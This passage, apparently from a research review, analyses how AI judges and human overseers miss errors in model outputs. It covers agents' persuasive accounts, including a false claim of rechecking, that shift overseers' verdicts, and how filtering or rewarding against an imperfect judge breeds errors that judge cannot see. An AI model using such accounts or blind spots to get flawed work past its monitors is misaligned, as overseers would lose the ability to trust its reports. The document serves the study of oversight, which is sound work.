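Each task was to find a restaurant that met several requirements, and the overseer saw the candidates with excerpts from real customer reviews. The assistant recommended either a restaurant that met every requirement or one that failed to meet exactly one. In one task, a customer wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and a modest price. The wrong recommendation was too expensive, and in one of the excerpts a reviewer complained about an $80 meal for two. Chen and colleagues kept the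 recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the account of the assistant's work. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have rechecked the requirement that its wrong recommendation failed to meet.

The table pools 4,551 judgments down to the half in which the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described.

| Account shown to the overseer | Recall | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
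|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus the claim of re-examination | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers caught nearly every error whatever the account claimed, and in 98% of the catches they named the requirement that the restaurant broke. But the longer accounts made them reject more correct recommendations, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The only clear change was a lower threshold for rejecting a recommendation, so the drop in accuracy does not establish that they became worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

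The effect varied between models. The false alarm rate of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two Claude Opus models changed too little to rule out chance. About 60% of the false alarms included a complaint that an excerpt didn't identify the restaurant it described. Adding the restaurant's name to each excerpt eliminated that complaint and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. Even then, the three open models rejected more correct work as the account grew longer. Qwen's stated confidence would not have helped to identify the false alarms, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 for wrongly rejected recommendations and 94.9 for rightly accepted ones.

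Chen and colleagues always showed the overseer the review that exposed the error, so their result provides little evidence about hidden errors, where a convincing account might still discourage the overseer from searching. Recall was also so close to 100% that the d′ values depend heavily on a statistical correction for extreme rates, so small changes in sensitivity would be hard to detect.

### Accepting a claim without testing it

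Some judges do believe the agent's account. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) gave three open Qwen models video clips along with the log of the agent that had made them. The models accepted between 78% and 90% of the clips in which the requested event, such as a woman drinking from a mug, was visibly missing. Leading closed models did not make this mistake. The result may differ from the restaurant tasks because checking was easier there, since the overseers could read the evidence against the account in a line of text.

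Judges can also be biased towards accepting outputs even without an explanation to persuade them. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judging feedback on students' programs recognised over 96% of the valid outputs but under 25% of the invalid ones. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The less reliable the checking was overall, the more its mistakes skewed towards accepting wrong answers.

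If judges miss errors because nothing prompts them to check, telling them to check should help. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested this with two older models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. Telling the models to verify the paper raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%, but they still missed nearly four in five errors. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any errors in which the text reversed the direction of a trend.

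A judge may even check the work and then discard the result. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the full record of an agent's work and tools to inspect it. They then added one false sentence saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. This reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the agent anyway. In between 67% and 75% of the two Claude models' reversals from right to wrong, the judge checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the false sentence. These shares are approximate because another language model sorted the reversals by cause.

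On four of the five datasets, a note that the work had failed misled judges more than a note that it had succeeded, so false alarms were more common than missed errors. On the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs, judges were more likely to pass faulty work.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a similar deference that leads directly to missed errors. They asked judges to check answers that cited an internet standard no longer in force because a newer document had replaced it. The judge saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. In some runs it also saw a line from a register of replacements. For 24 of the faulty answers, Shah and colleagues had deleted the relevant entry, so the register wrongly listed the old document as in force.

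| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty register | Caught with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

All four judges had the evidence and could use it at least sometimes, so lack of ability does not fully explain the misses in the middle column. Changing the register's line to the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not restore the lost catches. The warning restored them for three judges, but their false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 objected to 8 of 48 older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced, the same number as when it had no register. It seems to have stopped using the register rather than weighing it against the texts.

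Some automated checks lean towards rejection rather than acceptance. In *VerifierBench*, 19 models wrote programs to check agents' work. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of the valid work and rejected 79% to 96% of the faulty work. A model has to set a checking program's conditions in advance, and a valid solution in an unexpected form may fail them.

### Errors that lie between two passages

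Some errors can be detected only by comparing passages. For example, a contract may set a deadline of 30 days on page 4 and 60 days on page 90. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) planted sixteen contradictions of this kind in four long documents, then divided the documents among several agents so that none had a whole document. An agent that receives only one of the two conflicting sections can't detect the contradiction.

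A model judge can be given a whole text and still fail to compare its passages. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examined how language models explain security flaws in code. A judge that assessed each explanation as a whole passed 86.8% of those in which structured checks had found an error. In one case, it praised an analysis for tracing all the relevant steps, although a mechanical check had found that the analysis contradicted itself. The judge had apparently inferred that the explanation was coherent because each part sounded right. The 86.8% figure assumes that the structured checks were correct, so any false alarms would inflate it.

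An error's position in a document also affects whether a model detects it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) divided financial documents into three parts and found that models detected errors best near the end and worst in the middle. The models included small ones such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, so the size of the effect may differ for the strongest current judges.

### Evidence the judge never received

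Changing a judge's threshold cannot help it tell right outputs from wrong ones if its input looks the same in both cases. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its sources did not give enough information. A judge given only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When it was also given the sources, it pointed to a passage with a price range per square foot.

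Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source document on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by it. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, not far above guessing. With it, they scored between 77.5% and 79.5%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it did much worse than the cheapest did with it. The false alarm rate fell from 43% without the document to 15% with it. These figures imply that recall rose from roughly 58% to 72%, and d′ from about 0.4 to 1.6.

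Access to the source can improve a judge without raising its recall. On sentences from news summaries, a judge without the original article caught 93% of the errors, but only because it flagged almost everything, including 80% of the correct sentences. With the article, its recall fell to 84% and its false alarm rate to 31%. Its d′ rose from about 0.6 to 1.5, meaning that it distinguished errors from correct sentences much better, although it missed slightly more errors. On a set of answers written from retrieved passages, the effect on recall depended on the scoring. The sources raised recall from 65% to 91% when a model decided whether a complaint matched a known error, but made no clear difference when any overlap with the quoted text counted as a match.

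A judge can have high recall even when it sees no evidence of the errors. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. In one type, the agent refunds the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, but sends the same reply as in the correct run. A judge that saw only the request and the reply had a recall of between 34% and 76% on the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

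When Mohammadi showed the same model the full record and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. But it still rarely checked the reply itself. Another type of fault added one of four invented promises to the reply. The model flagged one of these promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. The model was fairly small, with 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

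Whether a judge catches an error depends on the question it is asked as well as the evidence it is given. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents gave false answers because a program had worded a tool's results misleadingly. Verifiers rejected all 46 of these answers in a selected set only when they were given the missing facts and asked "Is it correct?" Asking that question without the facts did not reduce false acceptance. Providing the facts but asking whether the output supported the answer helped only partly.

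### A fault that the scoring form has no place for

Many judges fill in a rubric, a form that lists what to assess. An evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its rubric leaves out, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out in a study of legal work. The most detailed case is an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the agent's built-in judge with people who read the full transcripts.

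The judge read scripted test conversations with five to nine customer turns. It gave each conversation separate pass or fail grades for whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. It could also note suspected bugs. A separate gate then passed or failed the conversation.

In one batch, people found nine recurring patterns of problems, and the automated system caught two of them (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate did not fail any of the conversations. The numbering of the conversations suggests that the larger batch includes the smaller one, so the two results are probably not independent. If so, the two catches probably came from a separate log of low scores, since the gate failed nothing.

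The judge's notes suggest that it noticed errors but misfiled them. In a set of 220 conversations, it reported a suspected bug in 125. A keyword search classed 114 of those notes as describing a fault in the customer's cart or in the order confirmation step. The form had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would have checked the cart for dairy first, but the judge filed this problem under "brand voice" as well.

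Even with the right category, the gate would not have stopped these conversations, because the developers had not connected it to the scores or the notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and it passed all 220. Of the 30 problem patterns that people identified across the whole study, 15 involved keeping track of the order, respecting limits, recovering from trouble, or safety, and the form had no category for any of these.

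Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the fault, but that the form and the gate then lost it. The gate's role is certain because it follows from how the system works. It is less clear how many of the judge's notes were correct. The judge wrote a note for 57% of the conversations, whereas two people who labelled a sample of 80 without seeing its output found defects in 15 and 9 respectively. If that sample is typical, either the people missed many defects or many of the notes were false alarms. If the notes were false alarms, a gate that acted on them would have stopped many sound conversations.

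Another finding was that the system caught fewer problems when the evidence was spread over several turns. Most of the notes concern those problems, so the low catch rate may come from the form and the gate as much as from difficulty following a conversation.

Zhang and colleagues studied their own system, at one company and for one brand, and the counts are small. One analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The scripts were deliberately weighted towards complicated orders, so the gate might catch a larger share of problems in ordinary traffic.

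Other judges have also found errors without reporting them. When Shah and colleagues added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of reasons a judge could give, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it for 14 of the 24 answers affected by the faulty register, nearly all of which it had previously passed without comment. The other three judges rarely or never used the new option, so its absence explains only Gemini's earlier failure to report the conflict. *ProReviewer* (2026), a system that reviews scientific papers, sometimes recorded an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. It reported 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers.

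### One model as both writer and judge

A model that made a mistake while writing a solution may find the same reasoning convincing when it checks the work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that judges were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. Across families, too, the more a writer's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more readily the judge accepted the wrong ones. Shared habits of reasoning would explain this better than recognition of a familiar author. In Hard2Verify, the evidence that models are especially bad at catching their own errors was mixed, because GPT-5 also had trouble catching Gemini's.

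*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared models' reviews of their own texts with reviews by other models. Reviewers labelled 45.5% of their correct findings as minor when they had written the text themselves, and 30.0% when another model had. This could mean that models overlook their own serious errors, or that they rate every finding as more serious when reviewing another model's text. The second explanation is possible because they also gave their false findings more serious labels when reviewing another model's text.

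OpenAI's coding assistant and its code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported how many known issues the reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, found in code written by Codex and in code written by people. Recall was consistently higher on the human-written code. Reducing the reviewer's reasoning also lowered recall faster on the code written by Codex.

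The two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. The errors that remain in a strong model's code could be subtler for any reviewer. Only testing an unrelated judge on the same code would show whether this or a shared blind spot explains the misses. The test also includes only issues that an earlier review model raised and people then confirmed, so it leaves out the errors that model missed, which a related model would be most likely to miss again.

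In everyday use, the gap looked smaller. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on its own model's code as on people's, though they acknowledge that the two sets of changes differ and that no clean measurement exists. But the share of comments that programmers act on is closer to precision than to recall, so it can stay high no matter how many errors the reviewer misses.

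## What do missed errors do to the checks built on a judge?

When people read only the outputs a judge flags, they can discard its false alarms, but they never see the errors it missed. The recall of the whole process therefore can't be higher than the judge's.

### The limit on later checks

If people see only the flagged outputs, then:

overall recall = judge's recall × people's recall on the flagged errors

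If a judge has a recall of 40% and people recognise 80% of the errors it flags, together they catch 32% of all errors. In the example of 10,000 outputs, 500 of them faulty, the judge flags 200 of the faulty ones, people confirm 160, and 340 go into use. Better training or more time per flag could recover at most the 40 errors that people dismissed, because the judge did not flag the other 300.

Even 80% may be too high. The experts in ReaLMistake did that well on short answers, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A flag that names the error should make the job easier than reviewing a whole message, as those physicians did, but people also overlook a judge's own mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model's ratings of teaching videos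 after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

The same limit applies when a judge passes its doubtful cases to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had a Google DeepMind model label 1,918 sentences from chatbot responses as accurate or inaccurate. The study measured the model's confidence by running it 50 times and counting how often the runs agreed. For the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, it replaced the model's label with a majority vote of human raters, which was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

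Those figures imply that the model mislabelled about 236 sentences, about 125 of them outside the low-confidence group. The procedure kept the model's labels for those 125, so even perfect human raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### What a clean result is worth

A person who receives a passed output wants to know how likely it is to be wrong:

error rate among passed outputs = (1 − recall) × base rate ÷ [(1 − recall) × base rate + (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − base rate)]

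The table applies this formula to the 10,000 outputs.

| Judge | Missed errors | Passed outputs | Error rate among passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 500 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| Recall 40%, false alarm rate 2% | 300 | 9,610 | 3.1% |
| Recall 40%, no false alarms | 300 | 9,800 | 3.1% |
| Recall 90%, false alarm rate 2% | 50 | 9,360 | 0.5% |
| Recall 90%, false alarm rate 20% | 50 | 7,650 | 0.7% |

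The original judge reduces the error rate only from one in 20 to about one in 32 among the outputs it passes. Removing all its false alarms would save people a lot of work but would not make a passed output any less likely to be wrong. Raising recall to 90% cuts the chance that a passed output is wrong to about a sixth, and most of that gain remains even if the false alarm rate rises tenfold.

When a judge passes an output, the odds that the output is wrong are multiplied by (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate), which is about 0.61 for the original judge. If a judge flags faulty and sound outputs equally often, the factor is 1 and a pass carries no information. This was the case for Mohammadi's judge when it was given only the customer's request and the agent's reply.

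A judge with perfect precision can still pass many faulty responses. On ReaLMistake's fact-checking task, the June 2023 GPT-4 raised no false alarms but caught so few errors that about 61% of the responses it passed were faulty, compared with about 63% of all responses.

High recall may not be enough either if most of the work is faulty. GPT-5 caught over 90% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify, but most of the solutions were flawed. The published rates imply that it passed about 46 solutions, and that about 10 of them (22%) contained an error. If only 5% of the solutions had been flawed, the same recall and false alarm rate would have left errors in about 0.4% of the solutions it passed.

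### More output, and more errors in each output

The number of missed errors grows in proportion to the number of outputs. If the system in the example produces 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000, a judge with a recall of 40% misses 3,000 errors instead of 300. Keeping the number at 300 would require raising the judge's recall to 94% or lowering the base rate from 5% to 0.5%.

Higher recall at this volume also creates more work for people. With 94% recall and the same 2% false alarm rate, the judge would raise 6,600 flags instead of 390. Trębacz and colleagues see this as a central problem for code, because the volume that models produce is growing much faster than the human attention available to check it.

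A single piece of work can also contain several errors. Suppose a program has five bugs and a judge catches each one independently of the others. A judge with 40% recall would catch all five 1% of the time (0.4⁵), and a judge with 90% recall would do so 59% of the time. To catch all five nine times out of ten, a judge would need about 98% recall.

How much this matters depends on what people do after a flag. If one flag is enough to discard the program, extra bugs make the program easier to catch, since a judge with a recall of 40% has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of the five. If people fix only the flagged bugs, three remain on average. Sending the program back to the same judge may not reveal them. On research proofs, GPT-5.5 seemed to miss largely the same errors on every run.

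Whether a judge catches one error in a piece of work is rarely independent of whether it catches the others. It may catch every bug in a program it understands well and none in a program it misunderstands. In the extreme case, the judge with a recall of 40% catches all five bugs 40% of the time and misses all five the other 60%.

In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared two proposals for a machine-learning experiment that differed only by one planted flaw. Leading models often failed to identify the flawed version, and the order of the proposals affected their choice. They also favoured designs that looked specific and conventional, even when those features contained the flaw. Real proposals are harder to review because they can have several interacting weaknesses and the reviewer has no sound version for comparison. *Tampered ML* therefore presents its accuracy figures as optimistic estimates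 for real scientific oversight.

### Critiques and debate

Some methods of scalable oversight have a model find flaws and a person decide whether its objections are right. In the simplest version, the person reads the work alongside a critique written by the model. Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries in 2022. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided. This is a relative gain, for example from 30% of the flaws to 45%.

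In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so the honest debater has an advantage. The person doesn't have to find the flaw in a long argument, only to recognise it when the opponent points it out. But if the opponent never finds it, the person may never learn of it:

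chance that debate exposes a flaw = chance that the opponent finds it × chance that the person accepts the objection

This is the same limit that applies to flagged outputs, except that the opponent, rather than the judge, has to notice the error. The opponent must also be willing to object. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that the simple form of debate assumes both models will faithfully argue against each other.

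*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how far the opponent's ability limits the result. One model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The study compared this with the same setup without the critic.

In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for right answers and the F1 for wrong ones) by 7 to 16 points. Judges accepted wrong answers less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. But in these three pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. The critics' mistakes were mostly wrong answers that they endorsed, so the judges largely missed the same errors. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

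In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and debate did not help. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

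Their results also weaken the argument that checking is safe to delegate because it is easier than solving. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at producing them, but this advantage did not predict where debate would help. That depended on whether the critic could judge answers better than the judge could alone.

Even when someone argues against the false answer, people may not be convanced. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement about a scientific or technological development and another copy defend a false one. One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Roughly half the people judging started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before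 the debate to 57.6% afterwards, whereas hearing from a single expert model produced no gain.

That is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs. Still, more than 40% of the final judgments were wrong, even though one debater always argued for the truth. In ordinary use, an opponent would first have to notice the error.

Model judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In earlier work, according to Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but otherwise it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

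### How people respond to a clean result

The calculations so far treat people's recall as fixed. But if people also read the outputs that the judge passes, a clean result may make them less careful. The most detailed evidence on this comes from breast screening, where software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms for over two decades.

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 cases, half with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty British film readers examined the cases with the software's marks, and another 19 examined them without the marks. The table shows how often readers called back the patients with cancer for further tests.

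| What the software did | Readers with the marks | Readers without the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

The biggest difference was for cancers on unmarked mammograms. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, but excluding them still left a gap of 33% to 54% in the unmarked group.

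Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or may have noticed an abnormality and taken the missing mark as reassurance. The published rates fit the second explanation at least partly. On unmarked films, readers with the software also called back fewer healthy patients, 6% compared with 12% for readers without it. Their threshold for calling a patient back was much stricter (c was about 1.2 instead of 0.6), and they were worse at telling healthy patients from sick ones (d′ was about 0.7 instead of 1.1).

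The comparison has weaknesses. Alberdi's team added the second group only after seeing the first group's surprising results, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with the software also did somewhat worse on the cancers it marked correctly, which suggests that the groups may have differed in other ways. In the earlier, larger British trial, 50 readers examined every case both with and without the marks, and the software had no significant effect on average.

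An average can hide opposite effects. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) found that the software slightly helped weaker readers detect easy cancers, but the six best readers' detection rate for difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower when they used it.

When software misses something, an explicit all-clear seems to be worse than no message. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), students searched mammograms for cancers after brief training. In some experiments, the software showed a message only when it suspected cancer. In others, it showed a message on every image, such as "Cancer Absent". The gap in miss rates between unflagged and flagged cancers was larger when every image had a message. The students needed stronger evidence to report a cancer on an unflagged image, but overall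 their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue did not clearly change. No group worked without the software, so the experiments cannot establish how many of these cancers students would have missed unaided.

Wrong advice can have a larger effect than missing advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

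More recent evidence is mixed. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found that AI support reduced radiologists' sensitivity (their recall on cancers) by 7% and their reading time by 38%, but increased their specificity (the share of healthy patients they passed) by 28%. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were better at correcting a wrong first reading when it came from an AI than when it came from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. So people don't always defer to software, and may even trust it less than they trust a colleague.

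In a close equivalent with a language model, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted quality problems. They started from a GPT-4 review for some programs and worked alone on others. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. The developers identified a median of 50%, whether they started from GPT-4's review or worked alone.

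The developers kept most of GPT-4's comments but concentrated on the lines it had commented on and found few planted problems beyond those it had listed. When the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted problem, their final reviews usually included all of them. How complete the final review was therefore depended largely on how complete the automated one was. A newer model would list more problems than GPT-4, but the developers' tendency to find little beyond the list would still matter for any problems it missed.

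People can also become more confident in a wrong answer while trying to check it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually right, gave them its answers and let them research the questions online. Their confidence in the answers rose even when the answers were wrong. In a separate study, reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

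Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia's team suggest that some of the original gains came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. People who do this catch only the errors they already know enough to recognise, and they will catch fewer as models come to know more.

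*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar weakness on questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Trębacz and colleagues have already seen developers start to treat a thumbs-up from OpenAI's code reviewer as a sign that code is safe to release. They monitor how many problems still get through and do not think the effect is large so far.

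### Several imperfect layers

One reply is that no single check has to catch everything. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's code reviewer as one layer of defence, alongside behavioural tests and monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions. They report that fewer code changes have needed later bug fixes, which is consistent with the reviewer catching real defects that would otherwise have been missed. A judge with a recall of 40% still removes 200 of the 500 faulty outputs in the example.

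Adding layers can raise recall a great deal if each one examines everything that the earlier ones passed. An error then gets through only if every layer misses it:

overall recall = 1 − (share missed by layer 1 × share missed by layer 2 × …)

If three judges each had a recall of 40% and missed errors independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the errors. The error rate would fall from 5% among all outputs to about 1.2% among those that all three passed. If their false alarms were also independent, together they would flag nearly 6% of the sound outputs.

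This calculation assumes that each layer catches 40% of the errors that earlier layers missed. If the second and third judges catch only 20% of those errors, overall recall is 62%. If they miss exactly the same errors as the first, overall recall stays at 40%. A layer's recall on the errors that earlier layers missed therefore matters more than its recall on a general test.

The mammogram data show two reasons why layers miss the same errors. The software missed 20 of the 30 cancers in Alberdi's set, and unaided readers missed 32% of the 30. If these misses had been independent, the software and an unaided reader would both have missed about 21% of the cancers. But the cancers the software missed were also harder for unaided readers, and the rates in the table imply that both missed about 29%. Among readers who saw the software's marks, that figure was about 41%. Case difficulty accounts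 for the rise from 21% to 29%, and the influence of the marks probably accounts for much of the rise from 29% to 41%. Excluding the six cancers that were probably invisible lowers all three figures but leaves the same pattern.

The code review experiment also fell well short of what independent checks would catch. Developers who were given GPT-4's list identified 50% of the planted problems. They would have identified about 71% if they had kept all the planted problems on the list and found half of the rest, the share they found when working alone.

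Using the same model for every layer causes a similar problem. On SPOT, o3 found an average of 18.4% of the errors per run and 37.8% across four runs combined. Four independent checks with the same average recall would find about 56%.

An added layer can reduce overall recall if it makes people less careful. Suppose people reading everything catch 50% of the errors. Then a judge with a recall of 40% is added, and people confirm 80% of the errors it flags. To still catch 50% overall, they must catch 30% of the errors the judge misses, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. If they check what the judge has passed less carefully and catch under 30% of those errors, the combined process catches fewer errors than people did alone.

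Layers of checking work better when they miss different errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that model judges reviewing clinical notes were especially poor at noticing omissions. The physicians in the study of patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a human reader might add most by catching omissions, although the two studies used different tasks.

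Variety also helped when model judges discussed a case together. Carro and colleagues found that a minority that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than one that started with the wrong answer corrected it, but that this pattern reversed with a more diverse panel.

People's judgment stays more independent if they see the automated result late or see only part of it. In standard mammogram practice, as Patterson and Kunar describe it, the radiologist reads the film before turning on the software. Laboratory studies have found that people detect cancers better this way than when the software's marks are visible from the start.

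Jain and colleagues tried ten ways of showing their fact-checking model's work to human raters. Raters relied on the model too much when they saw its labels, explanations and confidence. Showing them only the search results and selected evidence helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When raters had that kind of help on the low-confidence sentences, the combined accuracy of people and model reached 91.3%. As the raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

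## What happens when a judge that misses errors is used in training?

Developers use a judge's verdicts in training either as a filter or as a reward. With a filter, a model writes many answers, the judge removes those it flags, and the model learns to imitate the rest. With a reward, as in reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the judge scores each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Either way, an answer with a missed error counts as much as a correct one.

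Rule-based answer checkers cannot score open-ended work such as proofs or medical advice, and people cannot check every attempt a model makes during training. Pandit and colleagues point out that training on open-ended mathematics therefore needs judges that can check each step.

### Selection for undetected errors

Suppose 50% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain an error that the judge detects, and 30% contain an error that it misses. The judge raises no false alarms, and its recall is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The developer keeps only the answers that pass.

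| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 80 |
| Right | 50 (50%) | 50 (62.5%) |
| With an error the judge detects | 20 (20%) | 0 |
| With an error the judge misses | 30 (30%) | 30 (37.5%) |
| Judge's recall on the errors present | 40% | 0% |

A model that learned to imitate the remaining answers perfectly would be right 62.5% of the time, up from 50%. But its undetected errors would rise from 30% of its answers to 37.5%. The judge would now pass everything the model wrote, so filtering with the same judge again would change nothing, and a developer who relied on it would conclude that no errors were left.

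Real judges are less consistent than the one in this example. A judge may catch an error on one run and miss it on the next, and repeated filtering would gradually remove such errors. The example applies to errors that a judge misses every time.

Recall also tends to be lower on a stronger writer's errors, as in Hard2Verify. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which the share of errors caught by a judge without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the writing model got stronger. Nobody had trained the writers against that judge, so selection by the judge cannot explain the drop. In training, the writer's growing strength and selection by the judge could combine to lower recall.

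### Why more attempts don't help

A developer can also use the judge without training anything, by having the model try again until an answer passes. In the example, each attempt has an 80% chance of passing, and an answer that passes has a 62.5% chance of being right. The chance of ending up with a right answer within *k* attempts is therefore:

62.5% × (1 − 0.2ᵏ)

This gives 50% for one attempt, 60% for two and 62% for three. No number of attempts can take it above 62.5%.

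Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short programming problems. They used each set's original tests as the imperfect checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

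Real problems also vary in difficulty, which makes extra attempts worse than the formula suggests. A model needs more attempts on hard problems, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty of 0 to 8 for each faulty program that passed. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty was greater than 1, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

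Their checkers were tests rather than model judges, but the argument applies to any checker that passes faulty work. They also point out that developers use the same kind of selection to build training sets, so the faulty programs that pass become examples for the next model.

### Random misses and consistent misses

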